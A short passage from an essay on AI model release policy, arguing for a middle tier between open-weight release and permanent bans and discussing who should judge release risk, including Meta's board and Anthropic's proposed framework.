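A middle tier between open release and a permanent ban makes the exact position of the line less important. A developer might delay a model that falls just inside this tier for a few months, or offer it only through a hosted service. If that judgement is wrong, it does much less damage than a mistaken permanent ban. The middle tier creates two vague boundaries instead of one, but a mistake at either does less harm. The developer still eventually has to decide whether to publish the weights.

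It also matters who makes the judgement, because companies that sell closed models benefit from strict lines and companies that build on open models benefit from loose ones. Meta's independent board could help if it has the power to stop a release. Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act only on specified grounds, including an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would let developers challenge its decisions in court. Anthropic also wants developers to publish enough of their reasoning for outsiders to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. Critics could then check whether the same reasoning would also count against publishing a textbook.
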